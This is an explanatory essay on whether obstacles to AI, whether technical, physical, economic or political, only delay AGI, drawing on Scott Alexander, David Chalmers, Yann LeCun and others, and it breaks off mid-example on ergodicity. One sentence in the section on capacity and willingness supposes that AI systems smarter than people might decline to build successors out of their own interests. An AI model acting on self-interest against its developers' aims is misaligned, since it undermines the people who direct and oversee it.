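# Arguments that an obstacle only delays AI, and when they are valid

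## What does it mean to say that an obstacle only delays AI?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) or argue about its risks often hear the objection that very capable AI is not coming because present systems lack something, or because a shortage or a law stands in the way. A common reply, the delay argument, is that the critic may be right about the problem, but that it will only make AI arrive later. An obstacle, in this argument, is anything that someone claims stands between present AI and a stated level of AI.

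A recent example is *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), in which the American blogger Scott Alexander addresses an objection about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many critics hold that no LLM will ever become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They say AGI requires a new paradigm, a different basic approach to building AI, and conclude that it is too far off to worry about.

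Alexander doesn't dispute the claim about LLMs, only the conclusion drawn from it. Whether it follows, he argues, depends on how new the new paradigm would have to be. He arranges the discoveries behind today's LLMs as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, dates from about 2010. The transformer, the network design LLMs are built on, followed in 2017. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. As he reads them, even prominent critics think AGI would branch off late. Yann LeCun, who used to run Meta's AI laboratory, thinks the first AGIs may come out of deep learning, though not out of LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of ideas from deep learning with something else. If the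 missing piece is only as big as the transformer or deep learning, Alexander puts the chance that researchers find it within three to five years at 25%. People who expect AGI from LLMs alone expect it at about that time anyway.

### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. An obstacle stands between present AI and some stated level of AI, such as AGI.
2. People will overcome the obstacle or find a way around it.
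3. So AI of that level will come later than it otherwise would have, but it will come.
4. So some practical conclusion holds about what people should do now.

The person making this argument accepts the critic's obstacle, at least provisionally. Much of the argument's appeal is that two people can use it without first agreeing on what LLMs can and cannot do. Alexander mentions the more usual answer, that LLMs can become AGI after all, but doesn't rely on it.

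The argument then depends mostly on the claim that people will overcome the obstacle. Someone who believes the obstacle is permanent, meaning that no amount of time and effort would remove it, will reject that claim. Others will want to know by when, because predicting that researchers will solve a problem within a century can be sensible even when predicting it within a decade would be reckless. Each use of the argument therefore needs a horizon, the span of time its conclusion covers, such as "within ten years" or "this century".

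A claim that an obstacle delays AI also needs to specify the level of AI, because writers mean different things by similar words. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of existing by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Because this definition covers what AI could do, he separately estimates when it will actually do half of such jobs, giving even odds that this follows within ten years. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a lower level, at least as intelligent as an average human. He sets a much higher bar for "superintelligence", which generally means AI far more capable than any human. His definition requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

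An obstacle to reaching one of these levels may hardly matter for another. Alexander notes that examples to learn from become scarcer towards the top of the human range. This scarcity could delay superintelligence for years but have little effect on when an AI can do office work competently.

### Kinds of obstacle

Obstacles differ in what it would take to remove them, and it is useful to sort them into four kinds.

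- Technical obstacles are missing methods or abilities. LLMs lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world, LeCun told a press briefing in Seoul, according to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. AI can prove theorems, he observed, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old manages without training.
- Physical obstacles are shortages of machinery, materials or energy. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects the world to run short of computing power in about 2028. The shortage would do more damage than he expects if the search for better algorithms itself depends heavily on computing power.
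- Economic obstacles arise where people could do the work but nobody finds it worth paying for. As long as bigger LLMs keep giving better results, Alexander argues, the leading laboratories will not risk pursuing a new paradigm.
- Political obstacles are laws, treaties and other deliberate restraints. Alexander's example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which by his count has lost about five years to regulation.

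An obstacle can be of more than one kind. The need for a new paradigm is a technical obstacle, but if laboratories have a commercial reason not to look for one, the obstacle will last longer than the technical difficulty alone would explain. Political obstacles also differ in whether they restrain the use of a technology or its development. A rule that keeps driverless taxis off the streets postpones their use, but engineers can keep improving them in the meantime. A ban on training large models would be aimed at development.

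### Three conclusions that people draw

Once someone has concluded "later, not never", at least three further claims may follow in the same breath. They need different support.

#### "It will still happen"

The simplest version is a forecast, and the clearest example is Chalmers's 2010 argument that there will be superintelligence within centuries. Earlier writers had named dates only decades away. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted a machine more intelligent than any person by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He deliberately allowed centuries rather than decades, which he wrote made the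 prediction conservative.

Chalmers argued in part that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers responded in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) by allowing more time. He thought researchers would more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way these change by the end of this century. Another century should be enough for whatever else matters inside the cells and in the brain's overall layout. He added a further century for the body and its interactions with its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" but still thought them reasonable.

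The reply works because Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries for AI to arrive. Plotnitsky's objection adds a century or two, which is compatible with that conclusion but would have refuted a forecast for 2030. Chalmers made the same point in reply to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had argued that existing AI showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers said that this distance may cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but does little to cast doubt on AI within centuries.

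Chalmers's forecast also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops capable beings from using their capacity to build AI. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the necessary technology, or people could decide that superintelligence would be bad and block the research. He kept the definition narrow on purpose, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater. His claim is therefore about what people will become able to do. He leaves open whether they will choose to do it, and he doesn't predict that a ban would fail.

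#### "So prepare now"

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that the need for a new paradigm is no excuse for consigning the risk to "some vague indefinite future". The forecast that AGI will still happen isn't enough to support this advice, because someone could accept that forecast and sensibly leave the problem to people not yet born.

Closing the gap requires comparing how long until the AI arrives with how long the preparations take. The lead time of a safety measure is the time from the decision to start on it until it works. Suppose a method of checking AI systems has a lead time of ten years. If an obstacle moves AGI from five years away to twelve, the delay makes the method useful, provided work starts within two years. If the obstacle moves AGI to eighty years away, this particular measure can wait. Alexander's advice depends on his estimate that the delay could be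 short.

Chalmers gave similar advice without claiming that AI is near. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of an explosive rise in machine intelligence in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. He conceded that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but added that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it. His argument is that the work takes little effort compared with what is at stake, so showing that AI will be late does not by itself answer it.

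#### "So resistance is pointless"

Others conclude that nobody should bother trying to stop AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People may put barriers in the stream's way by banning some technologies and favouring others, but these "will only delay the inevitable". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate whole jobs, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there. Their commercial interest in the conclusion is a reason to check their reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong.

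The obstacles here are political, the kind that Chalmers set aside as defeaters, so Barnett and colleagues have to show that prevention fails. They argue that it does whenever a technology promises quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, though they allow that delay may be possible even then. They also recognise that a reader could agree that full automation is inevitable and still want to delay it, to keep human labour relevant for as long as possible. They answer with a separate argument about the benefits of automation, including medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. So even on their account, inevitability does not settle whether to resist. If someone wants ten more years before AI takes over most jobs, a law that delays it by ten years achieves their goal.

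### "Never", "not soon" and "not in that form"

The delay argument is a reply to people who say "never". Many of the critics on whom others use it have said something else.

LeCun, for example, concludes that training on text alone will "never" produce human-level AI. The Chinese news site DoNews reported his calculation on 30 November 2026 in Yang (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Developers train the largest models on 20 to 30 trillion word-like units, or roughly 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes.

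LeCun's "never" applies only to LLMs. He considers them useful but does not believe that they lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion to build something else. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which are systems that predict how the physical world will change in response to an action and can use those predictions to plan. Telling LeCun that advanced AI will come anyway does not answer his view, because he disputes what form it will take. The form matters because safety methods developed for LLMs may not suit a machine that works differently.

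Other critics are already arguing that something delays AI. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI that can handle unfamiliar problems, once said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. Replying that this overindulgence "only" delays AGI would repeat what Chollet said.

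The claim that AGI won't come soon is harder to answer than the claim that it will never come. A critic who expects AGI in sixty years can accept that people will overcome every obstacle, so answering them requires an estimate of how long that will take. Accepting the obstacle may also weaken the case for an early date. Many people expect AGI within years because LLMs have improved so quickly, but if LLMs are going to stall, that record is weaker evidence about when their successor will appear. Alexander recognizes this problem and replies that laboratories would need only a few months to try the alternatives they already have. This reply adds a claim about the speed of research to the argument that obstacles only delay AI.

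People who agree on when AI will arrive can still disagree about whether the delay is long or short. *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson's reply to Chalmers, argues that calling a development "soon" is often not enough, and that a forecaster should say which other process it will come before. A person told that cancer will kill them soon needs to know whether that means before doctors find a cure, or before their children have grown up. If the disease moved ten times faster than expected and everything else moved a hundred times faster, the patient might not mind. The same is true of "later". Five extra years before AGI is a very long time for a company with enough money for two, but a short time for a government whose safety measures take twenty years to put in place.

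## When does the conclusion follow?

An obstacle makes AI later, and only later, when four things are true:

1. People can remove the obstacle or find a way round it.
2. They keep trying until they do.
3. The delay is short compared with the horizon of the conclusion.
4. The obstacle changes only the date. It does not change how fast progress runs, who builds the AI or what kind of AI they build.

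### Obstacles that people can and will overcome

Suppose an inventor designs a machine to do useful work forever without fuel. When someone tells him that friction will stop it, he replies that engineers will make better bearings. They will, but more time won't help him, because conservation of energy rules out the machine however good the bearings are.

AI might face something similar. Chalmers concedes that human-level AI may be impossible if the brain depends partly on nonphysical processes that nobody can reproduce, though he sees little evidence that it does. But a permanent obstacle on one route need not block the others. Chalmers lists four routes to human-level AI: simulating a brain, evolving AI systems by variation and selection, having a system learn from experience, and writing the whole program by hand. He doubts only that the last will succeed. A proof that models trained on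 text can never become AGI would not rule out most of these routes. He also admits that every route had proved surprisingly difficult by the time he wrote.

The conclusion also requires people to keep wanting the result. By December 1972, when astronauts last walked on the Moon, NASA had already solved the hardest engineering problems. But the American government stopped paying for landings, and nobody walked there again for more than fifty years. An enthusiast in 1972 could have argued that tight budgets would only delay a permanent base.

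Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it, provided they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. His defeaters are therefore either a lack of motivation or bad circumstances. He concedes that the line between bad circumstances and inability is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either. This matters for arguments about chips and electricity, because a long enough shortage of either has the same effect as not knowing how to build the AI.

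Constant effort may not be enough either. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. If that is right, a field must increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year, doubling it every thirteen years, to keep making discoveries at the same rate. Research effort in AI has grown much faster than that so far. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented for a scientific field. Someone who relies on this growth is also predicting that its funding will last.

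Belief in the delay argument may help keep AI development funded. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. Each fears that another will build it first, so none stops. A government or company that doubts AGI is inevitable has more freedom to choose whether to continue.

### How much a delay matters by 2040

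A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a delay can change the forecast for a fixed date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI would have a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 without a certain obstacle, and that there is a 50% chance the obstacle is real. If it is real, she gives a 20% chance that it is permanent. If it is real but temporary, she lowers the chance of AGI by 2040 to 30%.

| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of AGI by 2040 in that case | Contribution to the forecast |
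|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is not real | 50% | 60% | 30 points |
| It is real but temporary | 40% | 30% | 12 points |
| It is real and permanent | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

Her forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 42%. That is a fall of 18 points, 12 of which come from the case in which the obstacle only delays AGI. The change matters to a ministry deciding how many doctors to train for 2040, because AGI has gone from more likely than not to less likely than not.

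The result changes if she asks about 2140 instead. Suppose the chance of AGI by then is 95% without the obstacle and 94% with a temporary one. The overall forecast is about 85%, and nearly all of the ten-point drop comes from the possibility that the obstacle is permanent. For a forecast that far ahead, "it only delays AI" is a good reason to ignore a temporary obstacle.

With the same numbers, a critic who convinces her that the obstacle is certainly real lowers her forecast for 2040 only to 0.8 × 0.30 = 24%. Someone who had been planning for AGI by that date would then have reason to change their plans but little reason to abandon them.

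### Many obstacles and one date

Critics usually name several obstacles, and showing that each will probably be overcome doesn't show that all of them probably will be. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance of being overcome by 2040. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are overcome by then is 0.8^5, or about 33%. For an 80% chance of overcoming all five, each would need a chance of nearly 96%.

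So "each obstacle will fall" does not imply that all of them will fall by a given date. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a related objection to predictions of catastrophe. He says they depend on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and if any one fails, there is no apocalypse. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes him in *AI Risk Skepticism*, which surveys reasons people give for dismissing the danger from AI.

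Shermer's objection is sound for a single chain of independent steps, but AI may not depend on one. The same money, chips and researchers can be used on many obstacles, so overcoming one makes overcoming the others more likely. If all five obstacles were cleared together or not at all, the chance of clearing them would be 80%. There may also be more than one route. Yampolskiy holds that dangerous AI could come about in an unlimited number of ways, so ruling out one does little to show that it won't. With three independent routes, each with a 33% chance of being clear by 2040, the chance that at least one is clear is about 70%. Real routes share some obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, so the true figure is lower.

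The length of the delay also depends on whether researchers can work on the problems at the same time. Five problems that take four years each would take four years in total if researchers could work on them all at once, but twenty if each problem came to light only after the previous one was solved.

New obstacles may appear faster than researchers overcome old ones. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds: stagnation, where bottlenecks grow faster than innovations; steady state, where they grow at the same rate; and singularity, where bottlenecks grow more slowly. In the stagnation world, researchers could overcome every obstacle on today's list and still not have AGI, because new ones would have appeared.

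### Horizons that nothing could refute

A forecaster can avoid most of this arithmetic by allowing more time. AGI cannot be less likely by 2140 than by 2040, so a longer horizon makes the forecast safer, but also harder to prove wrong.

In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the rate at which coal output doubled and predicted that, by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Because he gave a date, anyone alive in 2025 could see that he was wrong. By contrast, in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence carries events beyond human understanding, but he was surer that it would come than of how. Fisher and Severini report that he thought the process could not yet be predicted and was "not important". A critic cannot undermine a forecast like that by pointing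 out an obstacle to one process.

The error is to keep postponing the predicted date until no possible observation would count against the claim. Someone might forecast AGI by 2020, then by 2030, then "this century", and explain each change by an obstacle that only caused a delay. Any one of these explanations could be correct. But if missed dates never lower the forecaster's confidence, they don't test the forecast. Chalmers thinks the long run of failed AI predictions should have made people reassess their beliefs significantly, because many of those predictions had not been obviously unreasonable.

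Chalmers's own horizon, "within centuries", is open to the same suspicion, since nobody alive today will see it end. He thinks it is still near enough for the conclusion to be interesting. The claim also contradicts the view that human-level AI is impossible, and people who hold that view can challenge it now. Chalmers sets out his argument in numbered premises so that opponents can see exactly what they would have to deny, for instance that the brain is a machine.

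One can also reasonably be confident about an outcome but unsure of its timing. A geologist may be nearly certain that a fault will produce a large earthquake within two centuries and have no idea whether it will do so in the next ten years. That confidence justifies a building code but not an evacuation. Similarly, someone who answers critics by arguing that an outcome will occur within centuries cannot use the same evidence to justify emergency measures that assume it will occur within five years.

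#### How the two sides choose

Fisher and Severini think the choice of time frame explains much of the disagreement about AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. The philosopher Margaret Boden, a skeptic, rejects long-range prediction. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, is willing to compromise on evidence to forecast further ahead.

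A short horizon can lower a study's estimate of AI's effects. If an obstacle holds up AGI for twelve years, a ten-year study will leave AGI out, and its low estimate won't apply to year thirteen. Acemoglu has other reasons for his low estimate, including that in work where success is hard to measure, AI learns mostly by copying people. But readers who treat a ten-year estimate as a conclusion about AI in general are making the same mistake as those who take "within centuries" to mean "soon".

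Sceptics can also leave out the date. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, criticises the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. Steep growth does usually level off, but the slogan doesn't specify when. The forecaster Theodore Modis has long argued that Ray Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to flatten. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he called the exercise notional. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

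Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. They write that to show AGI is on the horizon, one must argue, among other things, that technology will continue to progress exponentially. That seems right for forecasts of AGI within a few years. But Chalmers allows centuries, so he needs progress to continue in the right direction but not to accelerate, because even slow and steady progress eventually reaches a fixed level.

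### When the obstacle changes more than the date

An obstacle that blocks one route to AI may lead people to build a different kind of AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm. Copying a human brain into a computer may not be, because a more accurate copy is not more intelligent. Suppose that every other route failed and brain emulation succeeded in 2090. Human-level AI would have arrived late, as the delay argument predicts, but making the emulations more accurate would not produce superintelligence. Chalmers expects that superintelligence would follow anyway, because emulated researchers running on fast hardware could look for an extendible method. His conclusion depends on that extra step, which a forecaster who treats the obstacle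 only as a delay will overlook.

An obstacle can also change who builds AGI first. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, it may be a company that bet on world models, such as his own. A regulator who had spent years getting to know today's leading companies would then have to start again with a different one.

A delay can also change how quickly AI develops afterward. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, or building larger models with more computing power. They would not have to repeat this for a new paradigm. If someone discovers one in 2030, he argues, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. The obstacle would still make the AI arrive later, but the interval between the first promising result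 and a very capable system could be much shorter, leaving people less time to prepare.

### Slowing progress instead of postponing it

Some obstacles pause progress, as the word "delay" suggests, while others slow it down. A two-year ban that left the field exactly as it was would postpone AGI by two years, however far away AGI had been. An obstacle that halves the speed of progress doubles the remaining time, turning five years into ten and twenty into forty. Adding a fixed number of years to a forecast is wrong for this second kind of obstacle, and the error grows the further away AGI was to begin with.

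Progress slows in this way when some parts of a job become faster and others do not. Suppose that a project takes ten years, and that AI speeds up 80% of the work a hundredfold and the remaining 20% not at all. The project now takes

10 × (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 100) = 2.08 years.

If a project would take ten years and AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole project goes a little under five times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the rest would still take two years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Such a bottleneck could last forever without preventing AGI, so even if something will always slow progress, it doesn't follow that AGI will never come.

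#### Writing software and releasing it

In software, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They measured coding activity by counting commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save together. The first generation of tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised commits by 40%. Adding the second generation, agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer, brought the increase to 140%. Adding the third, agents that carry out a task on their own, brought it to 180%.

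The gains shrank at each later stage. Coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Part of the gap between coding and releases arises because autonomous agents cannot release software themselves. The researchers therefore calculated no effect on releases for them, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). When these agents are left out, coding activity still rose by 140% and releases by only about 30%.

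Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly code substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. For a rough idea of what 0.25 implies, let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, and give them equal weight. Output is then

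*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration. The researchers' own model has several stages, but it also implies that automating one stage without limit brings only a limited gain.

AI can also make a human stage take longer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully reach the software the firms produced. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

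None of this shows that the bottleneck will last. Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly and had no data on programs that companies write for their own use. They also say their estimates may not apply to other kinds of work. Eastwood reports that they expect better AI to ease the later stages too.

#### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply the idea to society as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

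Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic answers that drug discovery is not the bottleneck, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the bottleneck, but they go further and ask whether regulators could change how drugs are tested, and how far computer simulation could replace trials on people. So they too think people can ease bottlenecks, though by reforming institutions rather than waiting for cleverer machines.

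Some people reply that AI will remove the obstacles to its own adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander points out that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire technicians and security experts and buy specialised software. AGI could do all of that work itself and train the staff. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and by most measures AI has so far spread faster. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI. He considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer wait, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability he gives to a wait of more than ten years.

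In terms of the ten-year project, Alexander is betting that the share AI cannot speed up will shrink. If it fell from 20% to 5%, the project would take about seven months instead of two years. The software studies don't show whether this will happen, because they measured tools that left most of the reviewing to people. His case is weaker where the slow part is waiting rather than work, as in a trial that has to follow patients for five years whether people or AI run it.

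Slow adoption delays AI's effects in offices and hospitals, but it doesn't necessarily delay more capable AI. Alexander's middle estimate is that AI will surpass the best human experts in most fields within four years of AGI, while he allows ten years for it to take over half of knowledge-work jobs. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. A sceptic who argues that slow adoption means slow progress in AI itself has to find a bottleneck in research.

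One possible obstacle is open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues report a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Computing power is another possible obstacle. Alexander admits that nobody knows how fast research would go if AI researchers far outnumbered the computers available for their experiments. If talent substitutes for computing power as poorly as code substitutes for human review, millions of extra researchers would add little.

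He also considers a deeper limit, which is that inventors usually need to tinker with one generation of technology before they can find the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a hundred of them into one year. He answers that the pace has already risen enormously, since people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC. This shows that the pace of invention isn't fixed. But there are also vastly more people now, with better tools, so the comparison is little evidence of how much faster invention would go if only the thinking sped up.

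## Are any obstacles to AI permanent?

The delay argument fails if an obstacle to human-level AI is permanent. Chalmers gives two reasons to think people will be able to build human-level AI within centuries, his usual time frame. People could copy the brain, and evolution has already produced intelligence.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers sets out the argument from brain emulation in three premises:

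1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

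He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer could simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and so could simulate any machine. He adds that researchers keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. One could accept that simulating a brain is possible and still doubt that anyone will ever measure a living brain well enough to do it.

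The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces roughly how a brain behaves and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his conclusion doesn't depend on their being wrong. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

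### What evolution shows

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and Bostrom strengthened this objection in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or only one in a trillion trillion, anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it happened. If the universe is big enough to contain such a planet even at the lower rate, people would observe that intelligence had evolved at either rate. Someone who first thought intelligence equally likely to be easy or extremely hard to evolve should therefore still think so after learning that humans exist.

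One argument that intelligence evolves fairly easily uses the self-indication assumption, the rule that a hypothesis becomes more probable if it implies that more observers exist. Chalmers is sympathetic to this rule. If the "easy" hypothesis implies a thousand times as many intelligent beings as its rival, the rule multiplies the odds in its favour by a thousand. The rule is controversial because it lets people become nearly certain that the universe is crowded without observing any other planet.

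Second, octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans. The selection effect does not explain this away, because humans would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid. But octopuses are evidence only about the steps that lead to octopus-level intelligence, and the step from there to human intelligence could still have been a fluke.

Because of these doubts, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation. That seems right, since the brain is available to copy no matter how much luck its evolution required.

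### What people can do and what they will do

Both of Chalmers's arguments hold only "absent defeaters", because people might be able to build human-level AI and still not build it. Of the defeaters he lists, he thinks unwillingness and prevention are more likely than disasters or shortages. AI systems more intelligent than people might also decline to build successors, because their designers made them reluctant or because they judged that successors would not serve their interests.

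In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom makes a broader claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture is of little use against someone who thinks AGI is impossible, because it covers only possible technologies. It also gives no date. And it applies only if research continues, so it would still be true if a catastrophe ended research for good and AGI never arrived.

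The conjecture is harder to defend if research in general continues for thousands of years but nobody works on one particular technology because it is illegal or unprofitable. It implies that people will obtain the technology anyway. That is a prediction about what people will want and permit over a very long time, and engineering arguments alone cannot support it.

### Gödel's theorem

Some critics deny that any machine could do what the human mind does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961 from a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system *F* that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check, a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

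Lucas reasoned that any machine meant to match a human mathematician works according to some formal system *F*. He argued that the machine cannot prove a certain sentence *G* that a person can see is true, so no machine matches the mathematician. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument and proposed that human thought depends on quantum processes that no computer can carry out.

Gödel's theorem is beyond dispute, but Lucas and Penrose also assume that a person can tell that *G* is true, which requires knowing that *F* is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and a computer following the rules of *F* can prove that too. If *F* captured everything a real mathematician would ever accept, including her mistakes, she would have no obvious way of knowing that it was consistent. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual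 Cognition* (2019) points out that specialists including Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman were rightly concerned about arguments that assume people are infallible.

Even if Penrose were right, the obstacle would apply to computers and not necessarily to AI. Chalmers observes that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. If the brain uses some quantum process that no computer can reproduce, engineers could try to build devices that use the same process.

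Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher, objected that ordinary computers could never create a machine of that more powerful kind. Chalmers replied that this is true only of a computer limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could observe and manipulate noncomputational processes in nature could direct the assembly of a machine that used those processes.

### Dreyfus on following rules

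In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for a computer to apply. He argued that using a rule requires knowing when it applies. If that takes a second rule, the second rule requires a third, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress in everyday life because they have bodies, skills and a practical grasp of their situation that they never spell out as rules.

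Dreyfus had no theorem, and his conclusion depends on the assumption that a computer has to work from explicit rules about the world. The rules a neural network follows are rules of arithmetic, and no programmer has to write down what a chair is or when to interrupt someone. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus conceded the brain might be a mechanical system of roughly this kind. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts heavily against writing the whole program by hand, but much less against machine learning or emulation.

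Chalmers answers that even if intelligence needs a body, engineers can give an AI one, or simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain. That simulation would take more computing power than simulating a brain alone, but on his view the need for a body doesn't make AI impossible.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that people are entirely physical but still think AGI is impossible. They made the case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that faster computers would not help because the problem is a lack of models. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living person in a natural and social environment, and they think nobody can construct an adequate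 model of such a system.

Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

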